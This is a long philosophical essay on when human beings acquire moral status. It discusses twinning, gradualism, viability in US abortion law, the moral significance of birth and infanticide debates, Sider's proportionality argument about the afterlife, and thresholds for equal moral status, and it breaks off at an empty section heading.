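Twinning causes more trouble for the first two steps. Pruss estimates that about one early embryo in 260 splits into identical twins. Suppose an embryo, E, splits into A and B. A and B are two different people, so E can't be the same individual as both. Nothing about the split favours A over B, so E doesn't seem to be either one. If so, A and B both began when E split, some days after fertilisation.

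Some philosophers draw the bolder conclusion that no embryo is a human individual while it can still split. In *Sixteen Days*, Smith and Brogaard (2003) discuss twinning among other issues and date the start of a human being to gastrulation, about sixteen days after fertilisation, when the embryo's cells arrange themselves into layers. Damschen, Gómez-Lobo and Schönecker (2006) reply in *Sixteen Days?*, where they defend fertilisation as the start and argue that Smith and Brogaard's own assumptions don't support the later date.

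Pruss has a good answer to the bolder conclusion that the mere possibility of twinning shows an embryo isn't an individual. An amoeba can split in two, but until it does, it is plainly one amoeba. Actual twinning is harder to deal with. *The Ontological Status of Embryos* (Lee, Tollefsen and George 2014) treats it as an exception, along with chimerism, in which two embryos merge into one. So even these defenders of fertilisation don't claim that every human being's life begins then. Pruss thinks that an embryo that splits most plausibly ceases to exist. If it had full moral status, then a person has died, leaving two others and no body, which is consistent but hard to believe.

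### Becoming a person gradually

Greasley prefers gradualism. She starts with adults, the clearest examples of persons. Abilities such as reasoning, communicating and acting independently set them apart from other creatures. These abilities all develop gradually, and an early embryo has none of them. She concludes that an embryo isn't a person and that a human being becomes one over time.

She also appeals to what people would do in an emergency. Most would rescue one baby from a burning building rather than five frozen embryos, which suggests that they don't think of embryos as persons. Lu replies that he would also save one baby rather than five people in their nineties, and he doesn't doubt that the older people are persons. But the obvious reason for that choice is that the baby has more life to lose, and an embryo that is later implanted could have just as much. Greasley adds in a short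 essay, *Abortion*, that if embryos were equal to children, miscarriage would be the biggest cause of child mortality, and we would have to ask why we spend so little on preventing it. These arguments are good tests of what people believe, but they are weaker evidence about whether embryos are persons, because people have been badly wrong about moral status before.

The main difficulty for gradualism is explaining equality. Williamson (2020), in *Personhood, Threshold and Equality*, asks why undeveloped abilities should lower a fetus's status if they do not give a 3-year-old a lower status than a 14-year-old. Greasley answers that personhood is a "range property", which everyone past a certain minimum has equally. Similarly, Fresno is in the middle of California and Blythe is near the Arizona border, but both are equally in California. Williamson objects that Greasley only stipulates this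 equality and does not show it to be true.

Greasley offers a moral reason for ignoring differences in ability above the minimum. Following the philosopher Ian Carter, she says that respecting people as equals means not examining how developed their abilities are. Life Training Institute's reviewer calls this circular, because we would owe people that kind of respect only if they were already equals. I think this objection is fair if she is trying to prove that people are equal, but less damaging if she assumes they are and is explaining what equality requires of us.

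The American philosopher Warren Quinn developed a more radical gradualism in 1984. Greasley describes an existing organism that slowly becomes a person. On Quinn's "process theory", as Conee explains it, the human being itself comes into existence slowly. A half-built house is a real collection of boards and pipes but only partly a house, and on this theory a fetus is likewise a fully real fetus but only a partly real human being.

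Quinn wanted to explain three common judgements: that even an early abortion needs more justification than removing a lump of tissue, that it isn't as serious as killing an infant, and that abortion becomes harder to justify as pregnancy goes on. He thought the welfare of other beings has a stronger claim on us the nearer they are to being one of us. If a fetus is already to some extent a human being, its loss matters to some extent, and matters more as it becomes more fully human. This view requires the puzzling idea of partial existence, and Quinn conceded that logic might have to become more complicated to allow for it.

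Hughes and Hughes (2022), in *Personhood with Human Potentialities*, combine gradual development with three distinct events: fertilisation, the primitive-streak stage at about day 15, and birth. They propose that legal protection should increase in steps before birth, though they accept that we can't work out what a person is from biology alone. A law of this kind would still need lines between its steps, because a court has to decide whether a particular abortion was legal. Simon Blackburn suggests, in an extract on Peped's *Simon Blackburn on the issues arising*, that gradualism might be enough if we only had to find the right attitude to abortion.

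### Viability as a test case

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the Supreme Court held that states could ban most abortions only once the fetus was viable, which at the time usually meant about 28 weeks. American courts used that line for almost fifty years. Justice Harry Blackmun had first proposed drawing it at the end of the third month. He told his colleagues that this was arbitrary, but that viability might be "equally arbitrary". Justice Thurgood Marshall favoured viability, partly because many women would not realise they were pregnant in time to meet the earlier limit. In the published opinion, the Court wrote that a viable fetus could presumably have a "meaningful life" outside the womb.

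The court kept the viability line in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992). The leading opinion said that legislatures may draw lines that look arbitrary, but that judges "must justify the lines we draw". It argued that viability was the most workable line and that the state could reasonably protect a second life once that life could exist independently. It added that a woman would have had a fair chance to decide by then.

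The majority in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) rejected all this and called the viability line arbitrary. It objected that *Roe* had defined viability without explaining why the state's interest in the fetus should become decisive at that point. It also observed that viability depends on things that have nothing to do with the fetus. In the nineteenth century a fetus might not have been viable until 32 or 33 weeks, but by 2022 the usual figure was 23 or 24. The majority could not see why a fetus's status should change when the woman travelled from a city with an advanced hospital to a remote place where it might no longer be viable.

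A strong objection to viability as the start of personhood is that it depends on the technology available. Two identical fetuses surely don't differ in moral status because one is nearer to an incubator. If engineers built an artificial womb that could sustain an embryo from fertilisation, every embryo would become viable without any change in the embryos themselves.

A line can move with technology without being arbitrary. A surgeon's duty to operate depends on whether anyone has invented the operation, but the duty isn't arbitrary. Viability could matter in a similar way if the question is what the state may demand of a pregnant woman. Before viability, ending the pregnancy means ending the fetus's life, but afterwards the fetus may survive, so better technology changes a fact that matters. This is the fairer reading of the line in *Roe*, because the Court explicitly declined to decide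 when life begins.

Even on this reading, viability doesn't fully support the law that American courts built on it. A fetus's ability to survive outside the womb is a reason to deliver it alive, but not obviously a reason to make the woman stay pregnant. Viability is also vague, because survival is a matter of probability and doctors have to decide what chance is good enough. The vagueness is the milder problem, since a legislature could pick a week within the plausible range. *A Moral Vindication of Roe v. Wade* defends the moral plausibility of *Roe*'s scheme partly with such legislatures in mind. The *Dobbs* majority left the decision to elected representatives. It didn't replace viability with another line or rule that personhood begins at fertilisation.

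### Does metaphysics settle the matter?

Much of this dispute concerns what human beings are and when they begin. Conee argues that answering these questions would not support either side. He examines four attempts to draw moral conclusions about abortion from metaphysics, including Parfit's and Quinn's, and finds that each conclusion rests entirely on a moral assumption.

Even if each of us began as a fertilised egg, it follows that killing the egg is wrong only if the egg was already a person and killing persons is wrong. If "person" means someone who makes decisions and has projects, it is easy to see why killing persons is wrong, but an egg isn't one. If the word covers every human organism, the egg is a person, but it is no longer easy to see why killing it is wrong. Apart from its potential, the egg is morally much like the cells a man shaves off. Believing in souls doesn't solve the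 problem, since a soul might join the body late in pregnancy or survive an abortion unharmed.

Conee replies similarly to Quinn, who relied on the idea that a human being can partly exist to explain why later abortions are more serious. Someone who thinks that a fetus becomes a human being all at once, when its organs are complete, can explain the same judgement without that idea, by saying that a fetus with most of its organs is closer to being one of us than a fetus with few.

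Conee's most awkward question for defenders of fertilisation is about contraception. The philosopher Don Marquis argued that killing is wrong because it deprives the victim of a valuable future, and that abortion does this to a fetus. Conee replies that the same future life is lost if contraception keeps apart a sperm and an egg that would have united. The potential for that life belonged to two cells instead of one, and he can't see why the number should matter. This applies the arbitrariness objection to fertilisation itself. The best reply is that before fertilisation nobody exists who could lose a future. Conee thinks this only raises another question, which is whether a single cell with no feelings or desires has any stake in its future.

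His general conclusion is too strong. Anyone who accepts that every human organism has full moral status has reason to care whether organisms begin on day 1 or day 16, because the answer determines whether research on a ten-day-old embryo harms a person. They can use metaphysics to work out where their principle applies, though it can't give anyone else a reason to adopt that principle, which is step 4 of the strong argument.

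Pruss tries to do without that step. He argues that killing Bob would have had the same victim as killing Pruss today, and would have taken more years from him. He adds that human dignity is essential to him, so he could never have existed without it. But someone can accept everything he says about Bob and still doubt that his dignity is essential. Pruss could have been the same animal all along and gained his moral status as he developed, just as he became old enough to vote.

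## Does birth make a moral difference?

Birth is much easier to date than viability or the slow growth of a mind. Hospitals usually record it to the minute, and English common law treats a live birth as the start of a legal person. But the philosopher L. W. Sumner called birth "a shallow and arbitrary criterion of moral standing", a remark Warren (1989) quotes in *The Moral Significance of Birth*. He meant that being born changes nothing about an infant that could affect its rights, not that birth has no exact time or that the day before would do just as well.

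Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*, says that anyone who thinks it wrong to kill a newborn but not a fetus should be able to point to a morally relevant difference between them. He keeps this demand separate from the complaint about gradual change. The demand would be reasonable even if fetuses turned into newborns in an instant.

Birth isn't a perfectly sharp line. In 2003, the United States banned a kind of abortion in which the doctor kills a fetus that is partly outside the woman's body. The law had to specify how far outside: the whole head or, if the fetus comes out feet first, the trunk past the navel. In *Infanticide and moral consistency*, McMahan (2013) thinks it would be silly for anything important to depend on whether the navel is showing. A more precise line wouldn't meet his objection, because he doesn't think being completely outside the woman's body matters in itself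 either.

### The case against birth

A fetus shortly before birth and a newborn shortly after have nearly the same size, shape and mental capacities, and both react to light, sound and touch. McMahan points out in *Infanticide* (2007) that some fetuses can survive if born about five months into pregnancy, and some births come later than nine months. For about four months of development, then, a human being may be either a fetus or an infant, so no general difference in capacities can separate the two groups.

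Tooley asks us to imagine a fetus that learns a language in the womb. Surely it wouldn't have to be born before it had a right to life. He also mentions conjoined twins who have learned to speak. Even if one twin would die if they were separated, that doesn't mean that twin has no right to life. These examples show that living inside or depending on someone else's body doesn't cancel a right that a being has for other reasons. They don't settle whether birth could make a moral difference for a being that can't yet speak or think about itself.

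The argument that birth makes no moral difference relies on a single comparison, so it isn't a sorites argument, but it applies only to late fetuses. To extend it to embryos, an opponent of abortion needs either a chain of small steps or a separate argument, such as the one about rational nature.

### Opposite conclusions from the same comparison

If a late fetus and a newborn have the same moral status, then either both have a right to life or neither does. In *After-birth abortion*, a reply on a Vatican website to a paper of the same name, D'Agostino and Nerozzi agree that a fetus can hardly be distinguished from a newborn on philosophical grounds. They say this is why many people oppose abortion.

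Tooley concluded that neither has a right to life. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A being can have a right to something only if it is capable of wanting it.
2. The right to life is a right to go on existing as a subject of experiences.
3. A being can want that only if it has the concept of a self that continues over time, and believes that it is one.
4. Newborns have no such concept.
5. So newborns have no right to life.

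Tooley's argument allows for people who are asleep or severely depressed, because they have the concept of a continuing self even if they don't want to live at the moment. He thought it also explained why most people think it monstrous to torture a newborn kitten for an hour but not seriously wrong to kill it painlessly. A kitten can want a pain to stop, but on his account it can't want a future.

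Step 1 is the doubtful one. Suppose a baby inherits a house, and a guardian sells it and spends the money. The guardian seems to have violated the baby's rights, though the baby can't want a house. Tooley answered that the child doesn't have a right to the house yet but will acquire one later, and that nobody else has one in the meantime. This is an awkward account of inheritance, and it raises doubt about whether rights depend on possible desires as closely as he thought.

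His view also needs a line, because babies eventually become self-aware. Tooley suggested letting parents decide within a period such as a week after birth, until psychologists knew more. He didn't mind that the exact length was arbitrary, because he was almost certain that any defensible line would fall later than a week after birth. According to Warren, he put the start of self-awareness at about three months in a later book.

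Peter Singer holds a similar view. In an extract on Peped's *4.1 Singer on abortion, disability and replaceability*, he considers parents who abort a disabled fetus and later conceive a healthy child. If parents may "replace" a fetus, he can't see how to defend a ban on replacing newborns, since neither is self-conscious. He once proposed that a full right to life should start a month after birth. According to a critic's account of a debate, published in Public Discourse (2010), Singer described this as a pragmatic line for legislators, dating from 1984. He has also seen some merit in leaving the law of homicide to apply from birth, because that line is easy to see and understand.

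In *After-birth abortion* (2012), Giubilini and Minerva define a person as someone who can value their own existence enough that being deprived of it would be a loss to them. Because newborns can't do this, Giubilini and Minerva argue that killing one should be permissible wherever abortion would be, including when the baby is healthy but would be a heavy burden on the family. They respond to the suggestion of adoption by saying that some mothers grieve more over an adoption than over a death, because they keep hoping that the child will return. They set no age limit and leave neurologists and psychologists to assess when a baby has developed too far for the killing to be permissible.

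Rini (2013), in *Of course the baby should live*, objects that Giubilini and Minerva conflate two arguments, one from the equal status of fetuses and newborns and another that independently defends killing newborns. Equal status alone doesn't justify killing either. If abortion is permissible because a woman may refuse the use of her body, it can be permissible even if a fetus has the same status as a newborn, and this doesn't imply that infanticide is permissible. *Yes, the baby should live* (2013), a reply from a supporter of abortion rights, also denies that the permissibility of abortion implies the permissibility of infanticide.

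McMahan argues that this solution is limited. A woman's right over her body justifies removing the fetus, and after viability doctors can usually remove it alive. So the right can't normally justify killing a viable fetus, unless a live delivery would place a much greater burden on the woman than an abortion would. People who accept late abortion for a serious abnormality, but reject infanticide for the same abnormality, still need to explain why they treat the two differently.

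He suggests that they start from the belief that infanticide is wrong, because it is more widespread and more stable across cultures than the belief that late abortion can be permissible. The historical evidence for this claim is mixed. Crisp notes in *Roman Infanticide, Modern Abortion* that the Romans allowed infanticide without restriction until AD 374, and Warren lists many other societies that tolerated it. But a practice can be wrong even if it is common. The victims were usually girls, often because their fathers preferred sons.

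### Warren's defence of birth

Warren thought that philosophers dismissed birth because of two assumptions they rarely defended. One is that only a being's intrinsic properties, such as its mental capacities, can give it basic rights, so that its relationships are irrelevant. The other is that a single property divides everything that has moral standing from everything that lacks it. Once we drop both, she argued, we can defend birth like this:

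1. Self-aware, social beings are persons and have equal basic rights. But we can have good reasons to protect other things strongly too, as we do with endangered species.
2. A newborn is not yet self-aware, but it has entered the social world, where people can know it and care for it as a particular individual.
3. If its parents can't raise it, others usually can. A ban on infanticide therefore needn't place an intolerable burden on anyone.
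4. Nobody can protect a fetus without doing something to the pregnant woman or controlling what she does. Giving it equal rights would severely restrict hers.
5. She is already a person and the fetus isn't, so her rights should come first.
6. The law should therefore grant an equal right to life at birth and not before.

Warren described the moral standing of a late fetus as substantial, and wanted the law to punish outsiders who harmed one. But she held that two people can't both have "full and equal rights" while one of them is inside the other's body.

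One of her examples was Angie Carder, a pregnant woman dying of cancer in a Washington hospital in 1987. The hospital obtained a court order for a caesarean section, although Carder, her family and her doctors all opposed it and the doctors thought the fetus was too undeveloped to survive. Both died soon after the operation.

The example supports step 4 less well than it seems to. Warren herself observed that the law can't force parents to have surgery to save a child who has already been born. If a fetus had exactly the rights of a born child, it would have no right to its mother's surgery either, so the judge in Carder's case gave the fetus more rights than a born child has.

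Step 4 is more convincing when applied to negligence. Parents who carelessly harm an infant may have to answer for it in court. If the same rule covered fetuses, a woman might face prosecution for smoking, working too hard or going to hospital too late. Warren cites a San Diego woman charged with felony child neglect after her son was born with brain damage and died. The charges failed only because the law wasn't meant for such cases. Giving fetuses an equal right to protection from carelessness would let the state supervise almost everything a pregnant woman does, but protecting an infant doesn't require such supervision.

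### Does birth change the infant?

Steps 3 to 5 are reasons for the law to begin a right at birth, and they would hold even if birth did not change the infant itself. Only step 2 might give the infant a higher status, and Warren was cautious about it. She conceded that a newborn may have no intrinsic property that a fetus lacks just before birth. She concluded that we should treat the newborn *as if* it had a stronger right to life.

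Warren did mention one possible intrinsic change. Birth might be like waking up, if the chemistry of the fetal brain and the shelter of the womb had kept the fetus from having many experiences. A rich mental life would be of little use to a fetus, whereas a newborn has to recognise its mother and signal that it is hungry. Warren called this speculation and didn't rely on it. It would also take a further argument to show that such a change matters morally, because we don't think adults gain a right to life when they wake up.

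Relationships are a more promising difference, but they can make an infant's moral status depend too much on other people. Warren quotes the anthropologist Margaret Mead on the Arapesh of Papua New Guinea. When a baby was born, the father waited to hear its sex and called out "Wash it" or "Do not wash it". The family raised a washed baby and left an unwashed one to die. If relationships alone gave a newborn moral status, the father's order would decide whether the baby had it. Public Discourse similarly objects that, on the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman's view, a law against infanticide would rest on adults' feelings and not on any right of the infant.

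Warren can reply that she never made relationships the only source of moral standing. A newborn without them can still suffer, which gives it some standing. But she accepted that infanticide might be the least tragic choice where poverty or oppression had removed every alternative. Her protection for newborns is therefore conditional in a way that our protection for adults isn't.

Since about 2020, philosophers have debated a narrower relational account based on parenthood. On this view, a newborn has parents who owe it care, but a pregnant woman isn't yet a parent to her fetus in the same sense. Orphans are an obvious difficulty for this view, because a newborn whose parents have both just died seems to have the same moral status as any other. A defender can say that somebody still has a duty to find the baby new parents. But the baby's need for care explains that duty better than any relationship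 it already has, and a fetus needs care too.

### An infant born at 24 weeks

Suppose one woman has just given birth at 24 weeks and another is 36 weeks pregnant. The fetus is far more developed than the baby by every measure. McMahan thinks the capacity for consciousness begins between 23 and 28 weeks, so the baby may not be able to feel anything yet, but the fetus very probably can.

The idea that birth is an awakening fails here, since a baby without the capacity for consciousness cannot wake up. The appeal to social life also faces a problem. The baby's nurses can see it and call it by name, but it can hardly respond to them, while the older fetus may also have a name and move when it hears a voice. If the baby's parents had abandoned it and the other couple were overjoyed, more people might care about the fetus than about the baby. Parenthood gives a clearer answer if it begins at birth,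 but the other couple could fairly say that they already feel responsible for their child.

The reasons that concern the law are much stronger. Any trained nurse can look after the baby in the incubator, and protecting it takes nothing from its mother's body. To protect the fetus against its mother's will, doctors would have to do something to her. This difference justifies different rules for the two without ranking the baby above the fetus. It doesn't justify killing the fetus if doctors could deliver it safely at no greater risk to the woman.

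The burden of pregnancy also doesn't fully explain a case that McMahan expects to become more common. Most people accept an abortion at 20 weeks if the fetus has a serious defect. If doctors could keep a baby with the same defect alive after birth at 20 weeks, the same people would recoil from killing it in intensive care. The burden explains this difference well when the woman doesn't want to be pregnant, but less well when she wanted a baby and ended the pregnancy only because of the defect, since she would have the same reason after the birth.

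### A fetus in an artificial womb

Suppose surgeons move a 24-week fetus, with the woman's consent, from her womb to an artificial one, where it floats in fluid and receives oxygen through its umbilical cord. It has left her body but hasn't taken a breath, and nobody has held it. People could reasonably disagree about whether it has been born. In an ordinary birth, leaving the woman's body, breathing and meeting other people all happen within minutes, so we seldom have to ask which of them matters. The artificial womb separates these events, so birth is no longer the clear line that appealed to lawmakers. They could make it clear again by defining birth as leaving the woman's body, but they would need a reason to choose that event over the first breath.

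Warren's argument supplies one. After the transfer, others can care for the fetus without touching the woman, so steps 3 and 4 no longer count against protecting it. On those grounds, the law should treat it much like the baby in the incubator. The awakening hasn't happened, and the fetus has little more social life than before, though its parents can now watch it through a window. Whether parenthood has begun depends on whether it starts when the fetus is separated from the woman or when the baby is taken home.

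Warren denied that the mere existence of artificial wombs would oblige anyone to transfer fetuses to them, since doing so on a large scale might be ruinously expensive and bad for parents and children. A woman who refused the operation would also still have rights over her own body, so the availability of an artificial womb wouldn't by itself determine what she must do.

A harder case for Warren is an embryo that grows in an artificial womb from fertilisation. It was never inside anyone, so protecting it never conflicted with a pregnant woman's rights. But that can't be enough to give it an equal right to life, because the embryos that scientists destroy at 14 days would then have one too. Being outside a woman's body removes an objection to protecting a human being, but it isn't itself a reason to protect one. If the reason is sentience, a late fetus already has it before an ordinary birth,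 and birth matters because the law can then protect the baby with much less burden on anyone else. For a fetus that spends all nine months in a machine, that burden never changes, so lawmakers would have to pick a stage of its development instead.

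## Can a tiny difference justify very different treatment?

Lawmakers who draw a line at a birthday or a week of pregnancy know that people just on either side of it will be almost alike. This is easy to tolerate when little depends on the line. For example, a teenager who turns 18 the day after an election can vote in the next one. But if a line separates beings we may kill from beings we may not, someone could be killed because of a difference too small to notice. A critic can then object to the size of the change as well as the position of the line, because such a slight difference doesn't seem able to justify such different treatment wherever we draw it.

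In *Hell and Vagueness* (2002), the American philosopher Theodore Sider based an argument on this complaint. He relied on the proportionality principle, under which justice forbids very unequal treatment of people who are very similar in the relevant respects. If Sally does her job only slightly better than Jimmy, a fair employer may pay her a little more, but not far more.

### Heaven, hell and one swear word

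Sider's target is a common belief about the afterlife, which he breaks into four claims:

1. Everyone ends up definitely in heaven or definitely in hell.
2. Hell is much worse than heaven.
3. Some people go to heaven and some go to hell.
4. God controls the criterion that decides who goes where.

Suppose God judges people by how many obscenities they utter in their lives, and that every number between the lowest and highest totals belongs to somebody. If we start with a person in hell and move to people who swore less and less, we eventually reach someone in heaven. So for some number *N*, a person who swore *N* times is in hell and a person who swore *N* − 1 times is in heaven. No just God would treat them so differently because of a single swear word. Nobody thinks God really judges people this way, but Sider's argument works equally well for gifts to charity, acts of kindness or any mixture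 of such things.

Many Christians would answer that God saves people for their faith, which someone either has or lacks. Sider doubts that faith is all-or-nothing, but he thinks the answer fails even if it is, because faith has borderline cases. A drunkard may genuinely repent every Sunday and relapse every Monday. A child may confess faith when it is unclear whether he understands what he is saying. Sider imagines a row of people whose states of mind run in tiny steps from clear faith to a clear lack of it. Somewhere in the row, a man called Gallant goes to heaven and his neighbour Goofus, who is almost exactly like him, goes to hell.

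God could avoid choosing a point in the middle by admitting only perfectly good people to heaven. But if nobody is perfectly good, everyone would go to hell, which contradicts the third claim.

Allowing more than two outcomes might not solve the problem. *Sider's Puzzle and the Mormon Afterlife* (2020) extends the argument to Mormon theology, which has several heavenly kingdoms. If one kingdom is much better than the next, someone who barely misses the better one has the same complaint as Goofus.

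### Why this is not a sorites argument

Sider's row of people resembles the row of heaps in the sorites paradox, where each heap is one grain smaller than the last. He has no solution to the paradox, but he thinks the argument about heaps must fail because some collections of sand are borderline heaps. His opponents' doctrine, by contrast, puts everyone definitely in heaven or hell, with no borderline cases, so somebody in the row must be the first to go to hell. Because this sharp line follows from the doctrine, Sider doesn't need a premise that tiny steps never matter.

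The proportionality principle is also weaker than the tolerance premise. If a tiny step never changes how we should treat someone, a thousand tiny steps don't either. The proportionality principle lets each step make a small difference. Imagine 1,001 people in order of merit, and afterlives that range in quality from 0 to 100. If each person gets a slightly better afterlife than the one before, neighbours differ by

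100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1,

but the first and last people differ by 100. So the principle doesn't imply that saints and murderers deserve the same fate.

It has that absurd result only when there are just two outcomes and they are far apart, because neighbours must then get either the same treatment or very different treatment. Almeida (2008) points out in *On Vague Eschatology* that if neighbours must always share a fate and anyone is in hell, then everyone is. Sider concludes that Christians should either give up the idea of divine judgement or accept an afterlife with outcomes between heaven and hell.

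Sider's objection is harder to dismiss than the sorites arguments about personhood because he agrees that the two ends of the scale differ. A defender of a line therefore can't answer him just by pointing out that difference.

### Would a hidden boundary help?

An epistemicist might say that faith has a sharp boundary, hidden from us but known to God. Sider finds such boundaries hard to believe in, but his main reply is that they wouldn't make the judgement just. Even if the word "faith" applies to Gallant and not to Goofus, the difference between them is still tiny.

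He compares this with losing hair in the shower. Suppose he learns that the single hair he lost this morning made him bald. He would have no more reason to mourn it than the one he lost yesterday. An epistemicist has to accept that there is a first state of hair loss worth regretting, but doesn't have to accept that it is *much* more regrettable than the state before it. Likewise, Gallant could merit heaven when Goofus doesn't, even though Gallant has barely more merit.

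The same distinction helps with the case, from earlier in the debate, of two embryos at slightly different stages, where we may destroy the less developed one to save a cat but not the more developed one. An epistemicist can say that destroying the more developed one would be barely wrong. It would be hard to accept that a moment's development turns a harmless act into one as bad as murder.

### The excuses that God lacks

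Human institutions make arbitrary decisions all the time, and Sider doesn't hold them to the same standard as God. A college has limited places and incomplete information about its applicants. If it has room for 500 students, it must reject number 501 even if she is almost as good as number 500. God, however, knows everything about everyone, and heaven presumably has enough room for them all.

A believer could reply that God owes nobody a place in heaven. In a parable in Matthew's Gospel, a landowner pays the men he hired at the end of the day as much as those who worked since morning. When the early workers complain, he says that they got the wage they agreed to and that he may be generous with his own money. God might likewise tell Goofus that he deserves hell and that Gallant has received a gift.

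Sider answers that the two cases differ. The workers complain that they got the same pay as people who did less work, while Goofus complains that he was treated very differently from someone of nearly equal merit. A landowner also has to limit his generosity because his funds are limited. And giving a bonus to some contented workers is very different from rescuing some people from agony while leaving others just like them to suffer. Sider calls the gift to Gallant "whimsical generosity", and doubts that most Christians would believe God capable of it.

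Critics have found other examples in which very unequal treatment of similar people seems fair. Almeida mentions a sprinter who finishes 0.002 seconds behind a rival and wins next to nothing. Dougherty and Poston (2008), in *Hell, Vagueness, and Justice*, mention lotteries, whose winners have done nothing to set them apart from the losers. (This is Trent Dougherty, not the Dougherty who wrote about noisy parties.)

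These examples show that the principle is too broad if it covers every kind of good fortune. But a race has only one first prize, and lottery ticket holders accepted the rules and had equal chances. Neither justification applies when nobody chose to take part and rewarding one person doesn't prevent rewarding another. The principle is much more plausible if we limit it to such cases, which include Goofus's.

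### Could there be nobody near the line?

Dougherty and Poston accept the proportionality principle for the sake of argument. They object that Sider must also assume that two people like Goofus and Gallant actually exist. God could have created a world with a gap around the line, so that nobody comes close to it. In their parable, the angel Gabriel advises God to do this. The angel Michael adds that God should hide the gap, since people who could see it might start punishing the damned early.

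Sider had called it "manifestly false" that such gaps exist, arguing that every morally relevant quality we meet in life varies continuously. Dougherty and Poston reply that we can't see enough of people's minds to know. They describe two men who each shoot a former boss and take the petty cash. One has no doubts about what he did. The other barely believed he had a right to the money, wished he didn't want it and bitterly regrets the killing. Their behaviour is the same, but their characters are very different, so there may be gaps between people that we can't see.

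They also deny that God's criterion would be unjust merely because it *could* have treated two similar people very differently. If a doctor's rule for distributing medicine gives the right result for every actual patient, it doesn't matter that it would have gone wrong for patients who don't exist.

Corabi (2011), in *Eschatological Cutoffs*, raises two problems with the idea that God keeps a gap between the people who go to heaven and those who go to hell. First, if people have free will, God would have to know in advance what each of them would freely do in order to keep the gap empty, and it is controversial whether even God could know this. Second, if heaven is infinitely better than hell, a moderate gap wouldn't be enough, because the people on either side should be enormously different.

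Even if Dougherty and Poston are right about heaven, their answer helps little with the lines that people draw. There are always teenagers a day short of 18. A gap might separate adult humans from other animals, but every child passes through the stages in between.

### Just out of reach

Almeida tries to show that a tiny difference can sometimes matter a great deal. Working within supervaluationism, he supposes that some people are so evil that even God can't save them. He calls them "irredeemably evil", which is a vague term. He then considers two neighbours in a long row of ever more wicked people. The first is a borderline case of irredeemable evil and the second is a definite case. The second isn't definitely worse than the first, but God can save the first but not the second, so Almeida concludes that sending only the second to hell isn't unjust.

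The obvious objection relies on higher-order vagueness, which is vagueness about where the borderline cases begin and end. In a row of patches that gradually turn grey, some are definitely grey and some are borderline, but there seems to be no first definitely grey patch. Some patches are borderline cases of being definitely grey, others are borderline cases of belonging to that borderline group, and so on. Sider had already used this point against the suggestion that God could admit all the borderline faithful, since it is also vague who counts as borderline.

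Almeida replies by choosing a different pair of neighbours. The first person is on a borderline at some level, while the second is "superdefinitely" irredeemable, meaning that he isn't on a borderline at any level. God can still save the first but not the second.

This reply comes close to contradicting Almeida's claim that there is no precise border between people who are irredeemable and people who aren't. His example needs two neighbours, one who is on a borderline and one who is on no borderline at all, and it is hard to see how that differs from a precise border.

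His example also depends on what God is able to do. If a lifeguard can reach one swimmer but not another a metre further out, nobody blames the lifeguard for treating them differently. The lifeguard has the same kind of excuse as the college with too few places, but that doesn't show that someone who could save both swimmers may save only one. Almeida himself suggests that we might keep the proportionality principle for people who can be treated nearly alike.

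Corabi's own answer is that the difference between none and one can be a difference in kind. In Catholic teaching, a person who dies with an unforgiven mortal sin goes to hell. Suppose Manny has none, Moe has one and Jack has 127. Moe's count is much closer to Manny's than to Jack's, but Moe and Jack have both committed a kind of wrong that Manny hasn't. This answer depends on what makes a sin mortal. If it is how much harm the sinner intended, mortal sins differ from lesser ones only by degree, so Corabi suggests that it should be the sinner's motives instead. He admits that this needs much more work.

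### The threshold for equal moral status

Theories of moral status have the same structure as Sider's afterlife if they put every being either above or below a line and give the two groups very different rights. Most of the reasons that excuse a college's cutoff don't apply to these theories. Moral status isn't scarce in the way that college places are, and knowing more about an animal's mind wouldn't tell us how much of a mind it needs to be above the line.

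In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls based human equality on the capacity for moral personality, which is the ability to form a view of what is good in life and to have a sense of justice. People have these abilities to different degrees, but Rawls treated moral personality as a range property, which everyone above a minimum has equally, just as every place within California's borders is equally in California. This explains how people with different abilities can have equal moral personality, but not why equal rights should depend on it.

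Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, illustrates the problem with an imagined theory on which being tall gives a creature moral status and anyone over six feet has it in full. If height matters so much, why does it stop mattering at six feet, and why is the line there rather than at some other height? Arneson notes that Rawls never says where his own minimum is. He considers replacing the thin line with a thick one, so that beings inside it have indeterminate status and nobody goes from non-person to person in one tiny step. But he thinks the position of the thick line would still look arbitrary.

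Many philosophers are less worried. Floris and Timmer's *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* describes the standard response, which is that the threshold is merely vague. Allan Buchanan grants that it may have "a fuzzy lower boundary" but says we can still identify clear cases. Ian Carter thinks that any threshold of such fundamental importance is bound to be vague, and Thomas Christiano accepts that we may not know exactly when we have crossed it. Defenders of this response can add that we should be cautious and treat borderline beings as if they had the status they might have.

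Floris and Timmer object that a vague zone has edges too, because otherwise it would spread over the whole scale. A being just inside the zone might get the benefit of the doubt while a nearly identical being just outside gets nothing. They also argue that vagueness is acceptable only when little depends on it. A parent can tell a child to play outside until it gets dark, but a term as vague as "dark" should not be used to decide who has a right to life.

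### A status in between

Jeff McMahan once defended a theory with a single threshold. The wrongness of killing a being below the threshold depends on the strength of its interest in living, while killing any innocent person above it is equally wrong. In *Challenges to Human Equality* (2008), McMahan lists seven problems for this theory, two of which concern the threshold. Children's minds develop gradually, so it is hard to believe that a child suddenly becomes everyone's equal. And a threshold low enough to include very young children should also include chimpanzees, while one high enough to exclude all animals will also exclude young children and some adults with cognitive disabilities.

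He therefore considers adding a second threshold. Beings below the lower threshold may be sacrificed whenever this prevents a greater harm to others. Beings above the upper one have the strongest protection and are all equal. Between the two, protection grows with mental capacity. Someone barely above the lower threshold may be sacrificed to prevent a harm only slightly greater than their own loss, but someone just below the upper threshold has almost as much protection as those above it.

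This theory handles the gradual growth of a child much better, since crossing the upper threshold brings only slightly more protection. But McMahan sees a new difficulty in deciding whether we may sacrifice one person just above the upper threshold to save many beings just below it. If we may, the threshold seems to give little protection, but if we may not, a tiny difference in capacity decides whether one life can outweigh a thousand. The theory can't treat this person as a special case, because everyone above the upper threshold is supposed to be equal.

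Ebert agrees that an intermediate status doesn't solve the problem. He proposes basing full moral status on the capacity for phenomenal consciousness, the ability to have experiences at all, which he thinks a being either has or lacks. This makes the line less arbitrary, because consciousness is a better candidate for a sharp natural boundary than rational agency. Floris and Timmer also allow that a basic property like consciousness might "click" into place when simpler ones combine in the right way. But many animals are probably conscious, so Ebert's proposal would make a mouse that has experiences the moral equal of a human, a conclusion that most believers in human equality want to avoid.

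### Any amount is enough

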